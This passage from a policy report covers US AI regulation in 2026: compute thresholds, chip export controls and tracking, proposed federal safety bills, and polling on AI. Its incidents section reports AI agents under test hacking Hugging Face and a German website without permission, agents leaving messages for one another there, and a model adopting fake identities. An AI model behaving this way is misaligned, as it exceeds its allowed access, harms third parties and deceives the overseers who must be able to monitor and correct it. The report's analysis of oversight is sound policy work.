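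In effect, the government took two advanced models off the market for 18 days without a disaster, a new law or a compute threshold. This is a poor template for level 3, because the government published no standard that a developer could meet, and some observers suspected that it had singled out Anthropic. But it shows that American officials can sometimes block a release under powers they already have. They lack a regular procedure for deciding when to do so.

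### The Nvidia scandal and the defence bill

Export controls had been getting looser before November 2026. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), though none had shipped. Congress had also failed to tighten the rules. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips, as part of the annual defence bill. Negotiators removed it after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

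Its supporters turned to other bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced in the House, would have made the Commerce Department notify Congress 30 days before approving certain chip sales, so that Congress could vote to block them. A House committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. But Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had endorsed criticism that the bill would limit the President's authority. The Chip Security Act was meant to stop chip smuggling, and the MATCH Act was meant to stop allied countries from selling chipmaking machines to China.

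On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations that it had helped restricted chips reach China. Huang acknowledged an affair with the former executive on 8 November and resigned four days later. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump lobbied its members. China's government called the espionage allegations unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

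Sponsors from both parties quickly cited the scandal in calling for the final defence bill to include the chip bills. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang accepted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had followed the rules (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia put national security at risk (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

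That same day the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to add all three bills to the final defence package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. In early December both chambers still had to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. By then the AI OVERWATCH Act had become a ban on selling China chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation or better. Lau and colleagues described an earlier draft of the ban as permanent, while Eastland says this version would last at least 18 months. The bill is also meant to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely in other countries' data centres.

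This fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window well. The scandal killed nobody, but the bills were already written, and Eastland's sources say negotiators barely changed them. The Senate's version of the defence bill already contained all three, so the scandal's main effect was probably to protect them at the stage where the GAIN AI Act had failed a year earlier. The scandal wasn't the only cause, because the Democrats, whose House leader supported the restrictions, had also just won control of both chambers from January.

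The opponents' best argument, drawn from a similar episode, is that export controls could push buyers towards foreign suppliers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 for a defence bill that put American satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers then advertised satellites with no American parts. He fears that chip buyers will also avoid American products, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Export controls do carry this risk, but it is a weaker objection to tracking than to a ban, because a legitimate buyer can still get a tracked chip.

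### What a tracked chip would reveal

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced chips sent abroad have a way to track their location or check that they are still in the owner's inventory. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Networks add delays, so the true distance is usually much shorter, and several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

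The chip industry's trade association called such mechanisms untested and possibly infeasible. Days before Huang's hearing, however, Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use software that can report the chips' locations for US government audits. Tracking honest customers is evidently feasible. It is much less clear that the software would work against a smuggler trying to defeat it, though if a chip stopped reporting its location, investigators would at least have a reason to ask where it had gone.

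A government would learn very little about training from tracking where chips are. Suppose inspectors know that 10,000 H100s have been in one building for 84 days. They can work out that the chips could have trained the example model from the first section, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but the chips might just as well have spent the time answering users' questions. Location gives inspectors only an upper limit on what the data centre trained. To find out what it did train, they would need records of how the chips were used, access to the site or help from its staff. Belfield describes a more advanced proposal in which auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips and treat a late answer as a sign that a chip may be busy with an undeclared run. Auditors could use this method to check whether a chip is in use, but they still wouldn't know what it is computing.

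A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A chip can be where its owner declared it, in Malaysia for example, while a Chinese company rents it over the internet. The Commerce Department partly addressed this in November 2026 by requiring a licence for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China. This requirement is closer to regulating training because it depends on who is using the chips and how much computing power they get.

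The tracking rule would also cover only exported chips, but American developers do much of their training in the United States. Biden's order would have filled some of that gap by requiring reports on large domestic clusters. A government that wanted verified limits on training (level 4) would need both kinds of information, plus the usage records. The United States may soon have the information on exported chips, which Congress wants for reasons unrelated to limiting American companies.

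### How far governments have gone

| Measure | Compute trigger | Main requirement | Level | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological models | Report runs, security and test results | 1 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | 1 and 2 | In force, enforceable since August 2026 |
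| SB 1047, California | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Audits, shutdown, no unreasonably risky release | 2, partly 3 | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | 10^26 FLOP | Publish safety plans, report incidents | 1 | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | 10^26 FLOP | Similar, with faster reports | 1 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| AI diffusion rule | 10^26 FLOP, for exported models | Licence to export | 3, for exports only | Withdrawn before companies had to comply |
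| Chip export controls | Chip performance | Licence to export | 3, for exports only | In force, but often changed |
| Chip Security Act | Advanced chips sent abroad | Track location or inventory | Part of what 4 needs | In the final defence package, not yet law |

Governments have reached level 1 several times without a disaster. The EU has also reached level 2, though it has yet to show that it can use its powers well. No government has used compute as the basis for requiring permission to train a model or release one domestically. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys federal bills that would go further, but none had passed.

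The measures that presidents adopted alone have been the least stable. Biden's 2023 order lasted less than 15 months and the diffusion rule about four months, while Trump relaxed the chip controls when he came to favour sales. The statutes are all still in place, but they are recent, and no government hostile to them has yet had the votes to repeal one. Presidential orders can still be useful because they are fast. Biden's produced a compulsory survey of developers within three months, more than two years before the EU could enforce its rules.

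The legislatures of California and New York both voted for more than reporting without a disaster. California's passed yearly audits and a ban on unreasonably risky releases, and New York's passed a similar ban. California's governor vetoed the bill, and New York's had the ban taken out. Different governors might have signed, so these cases don't show that rules beyond reporting need a disaster first.

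## What the AI incidents of 2026 changed

During 2026, AI models under test at more than one company broke into other organisations' computers without permission. No deaths are known to have resulted. By early December, members of Congress had written much stronger bills than those they were discussing in June, but had passed none of them. The year is therefore a test of how much a warning shot can achieve without a disaster.

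### Incidents without a disaster

In the best-known incident, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal test of hacking ability and that the agents ran on a model OpenAI had not released. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

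Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches, and another incident involved access to an online portal of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. On 4 September Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also hacked a German website in May and used it to leave messages for one another. OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks and kept it quiet (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

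By November no disclosed incident had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under this report's definitions, none of them was a disaster.

The German case also shows that an incident can serve as a warning shot only if someone reports it. Officials and the public learn of Birkland's focusing events at the same time, but here the public found out more than three months late. Under a reporting duty (level 1), legislators would hear about more such incidents, and sooner, though the incidents themselves wouldn't become more common.

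### What existed before the breach

Washington had begun to change its mind about AI in April, before the July breach, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the White House had until then spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and trying to override state safety laws. In March it had sent Congress its priorities for AI legislation, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) summarises as protecting children, holding down electricity prices, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching people to use AI. By early June Trump had signed his order on voluntary model reviews. The administration seems to have changed course because of a demonstration of what a model could do, before any publicly known breach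 led it to.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* shows that the draft already defined "critical safety incidents" and "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that would check developers' work. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

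Industry, civil society and labour groups were among the draft bill's opponents, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it harmful on balance because it would override state laws.

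On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors from both parties. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill was the frontier-oversight core of their June draft. The breach may have led them to introduce it sooner, but they had already written most of it.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day, looks more like a response. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after an incident, but only if the incident happened outside "structured testing" and the company offers the system to others. The Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. The sponsors either wrote most of the bill before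 they knew what had happened or did not have time to adapt it.

| Date in 2026 | Event or proposal | Drafted before the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos | – |
| 4 June | Great American AI Act draft | Yes |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; OpenAI discloses its part on 21 July | – |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act | Mostly |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Probably in part |
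| Early September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a ban on superintelligence | Unclear |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Unclear |
| Early October | White House presents its Super Intelligence Force | Unclear |
| 16 October | Politico publishes Anthropic's draft bill | Partly, from a framework of June |
| 19 November | Revised FRONTIER Act and outline of the SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER partly |
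| 30 November | Anthropic's chief executive proposes limits on the pace of development | No sign of it |
| 2 December | Draft text of the SAFE AI Act | No sign of it |
| Early December | MONITOR Act; 31 December deadline for hiring auditors | No sign of it |

Some of the ideas are older than the table suggests. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes a September 2025 bill that would have given the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme to test advanced AI systems.

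### Voluntary promises from the companies

Congress was slow to react at first. The Senate was in recess until 14 September, and Irwin found most legislators busy with other things. On 10 September Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. A month later, a bill that the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were reportedly preparing still seemed a long way from a deal, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. Members had also introduced dozens of other AI bills by mid-September, some to help the industry and some to regulate it (Bullis (2026), *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

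The White House acted first, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term for AI that is more capable than people. AP describes the accord as voluntary and says it opened the door to later regulation but relied mainly on measures such as internal and external safety auditors. In early October the White House presented a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer.

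This resembles level 2, outside audit and testing, but companies have only promised to comply, so missing the deadline would not break the law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

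The TSA issued binding orders only three weeks after the Colonial Pipeline attack because it already had the power to do so. The Trump administration also had powers it could use. It could have tried to revive the compulsory reporting that Biden had imposed under the Defense Production Act, and in June it had used export law to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. After the breach, it preferred voluntary measures. A slow Congress is therefore not the only reason there is no binding federal rule. Even after a shock, officials who already have the power to impose requirements may choose not to use it.

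The responses in the European Union and Britain came from institutions that already existed. The EU used its powers when its AI Office questioned developers in August and November. Irwin notes that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that an Anthropic model had taken on "multiple fake identities".

### Who the bills would cover, and who could stop a model

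The Kill Switch Act sets its compute threshold in dollars. It applies only if training the system takes more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour for an H100, that buys 40 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP if the chips run at half their peak speed. This falls between the European threshold and the revoked American one. If the rental price halves, the same money buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold in FLOP therefore rises as compute gets cheaper, which keeps the number of covered companies small but exempts models that the bill would once have covered.

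The bill also has a revenue test. A company that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A system that went on sale last month would not have earned that much, so the shutdown power might not apply to a company's newest model unless DHS treated it as a version of an older one. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. DHS would have to write the rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Apart from the reporting duty, the bill doesn't fit neatly into any of the four levels, because officials would step in only after something had gone wrong.

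Three other bills would have officials or outside testers examine models before anything goes wrong. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft text of the SAFE AI Act followed in early December. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs wrote the SAFE AI Act with Republican Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues write that all three bills would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October.

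| Proposal | Who examines the models | Power to stop a model | Stronger state laws | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Only through a federal judge, for very large and near-term risks | Overrides some | 1 and 2 |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models | Remain in force | 2, partly 3 |
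| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Remain in force | 3, for release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block a release | Remain in force | 2 and 3, with possible limits on development |

Anthropic's draft has the narrowest power to stop a model. According to Baker Botts, the government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and the bill would bar every other agency from suspending one. Officials could act before a disaster, but they would have to prove that one of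 that size was close. The Hugging Face breach did far less damage than that, so they would have had to base their case on what the agents might do next.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The Commerce Department's restriction of Anthropic's models in June supports his argument, because the department didn't need a judge's approval. But it published no standard for that decision, and some observers suspected a grudge, so a court could provide a check on decisions of this kind.

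FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private verifiers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports the idea, argues in a press release on Capitol Releases that AI changes too fast for fixed rules and that competing verifiers could keep up. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology doubts that outside testers can change a company's behaviour without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). MONITOR partly answers her objection, because a developer could not release a model without approval. FRONTIER answers it less well because it contains no binding safety standards, so a verifier who found a problem might have little to measure it against unless the model was dangerous enough to block.

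SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models against government standards before release or internal use. This is closest to the lesson of the Hugging Face breach, which involved a model the public could not access. An approval system that covered only release, as Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's, would not yet have applied. SAFE would also hold developers liable for unintended things their models do to third parties.

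SAFE would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of its other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the bill became law in January 2027, companies would not face most of its duties until July 2028.

### How close the administration already is to licensing

Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If so, the United States already has something like level 3 for releases. But the published rules don't go that far, because the June order lets companies decline a review.

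But a developer that remembers how the Commerce Department treated Anthropic in June may see a polite request for early access as a condition of release. If so, the administration has an informal approval process with no published criteria, deadline or appeal, and a licensing law could suit companies better. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of one order against one company and a short remark in a newsletter. Stronger evidence would be a developer delaying or changing a release at the reviewers' request.

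Two other proposals would go further than MONITOR. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework of 1 October would require every AI company to obtain a public charter, and one worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. This is level 3 for companies as well as models, triggered by a company's value instead of compute. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that the framework doesn't define "AI company" and that Jayapal has not introduced it as a bill.

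Sanders and Casar want to permanently ban superintelligence, which Casar describes as "AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Officials can't observe before training whether a system will be that powerful, and afterwards it may be too late. To enforce the ban in time, they would probably need a proxy they can measure in advance, and compute is the obvious candidate.

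### Whether SAFE could limit training compute

The incidents did not produce a new FLOP threshold, but compute has come back into the debate because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Several new proposals try to slow this process, and one way to do that is to ration compute.

SAFE would let CAISI require companies to specify and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". The wording doesn't mention compute, but compute is an input in the ordinary sense of the word, as are data and researchers' work. CAISI could argue that the power covers the FLOP used in a training run, the number of chips assigned to it or the compute used for experiments. A company could answer that Congress would have named such an important limit if it had meant to allow one. The sponsors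 could settle the question by listing compute in the final bill, but that might lose them votes.

The draft seems to have companies state the limits they will follow, so the limits might vary between companies. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. If the power over inputs covers compute, SAFE would supply the domestic half of level 4, but it would not show whether China was accepting similar limits.

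California is considering a more explicit limit. Governor Gavin Newsom has recommended giving the state power to cap how much compute a company can use for AI systems that do AI research. He also proposes emergency shutdown orders, continuing oversight by independent evaluators and kill switches that the models can't disable. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin calls the plan much stronger than anything he has seen a government propose. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue the plan.

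Such a cap would be harder to check than the total compute used in a training run. Inspectors would have to distinguish a data centre's AI-run research jobs from those of human researchers who had used an AI system to write the code. They could ask companies to record who or what started each job and how many chip-hours it used, but companies would have a reason to put a person's name on work that was mostly automated. A limit on all research compute would be easier to verify, but it would also restrict a larger amount of harmless work.

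Amodei proposed on 30 November that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future models. Companies would also have to assess the risks of training and internal use, and give evaluators access similar to an employee's. The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards. This is a requirement for permission to train, or something close to it, that depends on a model's capabilities.

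### What the incidents moved

The incidents clearly affected the agenda. When Jacobs presented SAFE, she complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments", and Beyer cited "recent AI incidents" as a reason to hurry (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". More than two dozen House members have formed a caucus on AI safety, and Lau and colleagues report that it will investigate the causes of future incidents and advise Congress on how to respond.

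The drafts also became stronger, but this is harder to attribute to the incidents. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The November version would override only weaker state laws, and it adds duties to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement. Public disclosures of the incidents ran from July to September, yet Anthropic's October draft would still have overridden some state laws. The change on pre-emption came in November, after Democrats had won control of the next Congress, so the election probably mattered more to it than the breach did. The breach more plausibly influenced the rules for internal testing and use, because the Hugging Face agents were running inside a company's own test.

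The stronger version of FRONTIER also has less political support and is less likely to become law. Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes by early December, and of the three new bills only SAFE had a Republican sponsor.

Companies also became more supportive of regulation, though not always as much as it seems. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and now supports the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. But it said in 2024 that it preferred federal rules, and the original FRONTIER Act would have restricted what states could add. Its position on the revised bill, which lets states go further, would be better evidence of whether it has changed its mind.

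Anthropic's shift is more striking. In October it was circulating a bill that would have required the government to go to court before halting a model. Six weeks later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to be able to block training and accepted that states could pass stricter laws. The company has also postponed the pretraining of its next advanced model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. InfoCom reports that Amodei denied a security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day waiting period itself, much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require, perhaps because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals.

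Newsom's recommendations include stronger versions of the audits and the shutdown duty in SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024. No disaster happened in between, which counts against the idea that politicians need one before they will support more than reporting requirements. Still, he took less political risk by recommending these rules than he would have by signing them, since he is leaving office and his successor will have to deal with the companies' objections.

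By early December, the incidents had not produced a federal statute. AP found no consensus on which ideas should go into one, or on whether it should override state laws. Trump opposes anything that might slow the industry, and Wiblin doubts that the votes exist to overcome a veto. Still, less than five months had passed since the breach, which is too little time to conclude that the incidents won't lead to a statute. The 1938 drug law took about eight months after the sulfanilamide deaths, even though a bill was already before Congress.

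The comparison with the Nvidia scandal is less encouraging. Five weeks after the *New York Times* reported the espionage allegations against a former Megaspeed executive, negotiators had added three chip bills to the annual defence package. Those bills were already in the Senate's version of the package, had support from leaders of both parties and were aimed mainly at China. The safety bills, FRONTIER and the Kill Switch Act, had also been drafted, but they were aimed at American companies, and their supporters still disagreed about the states. Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the new members arrive in January, but it was still in committee in late November.

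The states have gone further in law. California passed several AI safety laws in the autumn, and its attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Wiblin. Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. That requirement is level 2, and the statute predates the breach.

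## Public concern and how much it moves legislators

Most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that majority had not grown a few days after OpenAI disclosed its part. Legislators who want stricter oversight have therefore had public opinion on their side for some time. But they have mostly lacked salience, which means that voters care enough about an issue to choose a candidate over it, rather than just agreeing when a pollster asks.

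### Opinion before and after the breach

YouGov regularly polls Americans for *The Economist* on whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly. The table combines its 2026 results from Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), YouGov (2026) and Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026).

| Dates in 2026 | "Too quickly" | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
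| Mid-May | Over 70% | 77% | 68% |
| 29 May – 1 June | 65% | 71% | 66% |
| 25–27 July | 63% | 68% | 56% |
| 2–5 October (registered voters) | 71% | 82% | 59% |

YouGov's July poll of 1,559 adult citizens, taken within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, shows no jump. The October figure is higher, but it covers only registered voters and roughly matches the mid-May level. The gap between the parties grew much more, from 5 points in early June to 23 in October, and most of the rise since July was among Democrats. By October people had also heard Anthropic's chief executive call for a slower pace and one of its researchers warn that AI could kill everyone, while Democratic candidates were attacking Trump for resisting regulation. The breach may have contributed to the rise, but the polls can't separate its effect from everything else.

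Other surveys also show small changes. In September, Reuters and the pollster Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's had the same, the margin on the difference is about 4 points, so the rise could be chance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought there was too little regulation of AI in February and March, and 68% in June and July, mostly before OpenAI's disclosure. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% were worried about AI's pace, almost the same share as YouGov found in July.

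Support for a slowdown dates back to at least July 2023, when 72% of the 1,001 people YouGov polled for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, preferred to slow AI down, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). General views of AI have worsened since then, though not steadily. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes improved for two years before cooling in 2026. In that survey, the share of adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, according to Semafor. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already reported worsening views in March, so the decline began before the breach.

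### How the wording changes the answer

In September 2026 alone, support for slowing or pausing AI ranged from under half to more than three quarters, depending on the question. The AP-NORC figures below come from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), the CBS and Quinnipiac figures from Hendrix, and the Politico figures from *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (Irtafax, 2026). The figures from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, come from Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

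| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 US adults | AI is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 US adults | Companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or go faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| Reuters/Ipsos, ending 20 September | 1,277 US adults | Slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
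| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 US adults | Companies should stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | Over 2,000 in each of six countries | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |
| Data for Progress, early September | Over 1,300 likely US voters | Support or oppose the Sanders–Casar proposal to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |

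In a CBS poll, 12% of Americans said that companies should stop, compared with 30% in a Quinnipiac poll about a week later. CBS offered a halt with no stated end. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems" and offered a halt that would end once someone had evaluated their safety, which is close to a licence (level 3). People seem much more willing to accept a conditional halt than an open-ended one, although neither question specified who would evaluate the systems or how long that might take.

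Support falls when the question includes a reason to continue. About half of the people in Public First's six countries wanted a pause when the alternative was "significant benefits", compared with 68% for the Sanders–Casar proposal. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, a result similar to Data for Progress's. These polls differ in more than wording, so the stated benefits don't explain the whole gap. But opponents of a real bill would talk about those benefits, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to how much support would remain after a campaign.

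The effect of mentioning China also depends on the question. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach in December 2025, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute worded the argument that America should build advanced AI before China in five different ways, and most people rejected it each time, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China, even though most also want companies to slow down or stop. People can hold both opinions in a poll, but a legislator voting on a pause might have to choose between them. Almost half of Trump's voters told Public First that the United States should not fall behind other countries, even if staying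 ahead meant taking risks. A verified limit (level 4) would bind China too, so questions about America slowing down alone are poor evidence of what people would think of one.

Milder oversight is popular. In 2025, Gallup found that majorities supported government regulation of AI and testing by independent experts, which are roughly levels 1 and 2. Three 2025 surveys by the Institute for Family Studies (2026) found overwhelming opposition in both parties to overriding state AI laws. But none of the questions above mentioned a compute threshold, and hardly anyone outside the field would have a view on whether it should be 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Even if voters want a regulator, legislators will have to decide which models it should cover.

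Voters also disagree on who should regulate AI. Fox found them split between the technology industry itself (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to do a good job on AI, more than trust the Democrats (23%) or the Republicans (21%).

### Few people vote on it

In an open-ended *New York Times*/Siena poll shortly before the November elections, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The economy came first with 22%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem.

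The exit polls seem to contradict this, but they let voters call several issues major, whereas the pre-election question let them name only one. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that they were a major factor for over half of voters. A voter who can name only one issue will usually choose the economy, even if data centres matter to them too. Asking about data centres also reminds people of them. The pre-election question is therefore a better measure of how many votes an issue decides by itself, and the exit polls are a better measure of how many voters have it in mind at all.

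The NBC result does not seem to give legislators a mandate for oversight of AI training, although Lau and colleagues think it appears to give them one on AI policy. The question Nazzaro and Frazin describe was about data centres, which people dislike for many reasons unrelated to the models inside them.

Hashim and colleagues make a good case that an issue can matter even when few voters prioritise it. Gun safety and abortion have never been among most voters' top five issues, they write, yet people who vote only on one of them can swing elections. AI influenced almost nobody's vote at the previous election, but it ranked above crime in the *Times*/Siena poll of battleground states. Candidates evidently thought it worth mentioning, since technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising. Much of that advertising was about data centres and tax breaks, though one advertisement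 in Montana featured a safety researcher warning of human extinction.

### Which worries lead to oversight of training

Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centres in November, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Ohio banned data centre construction outright, and Maine adopted a 180-day moratorium. The count is slightly too high because it includes a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage.

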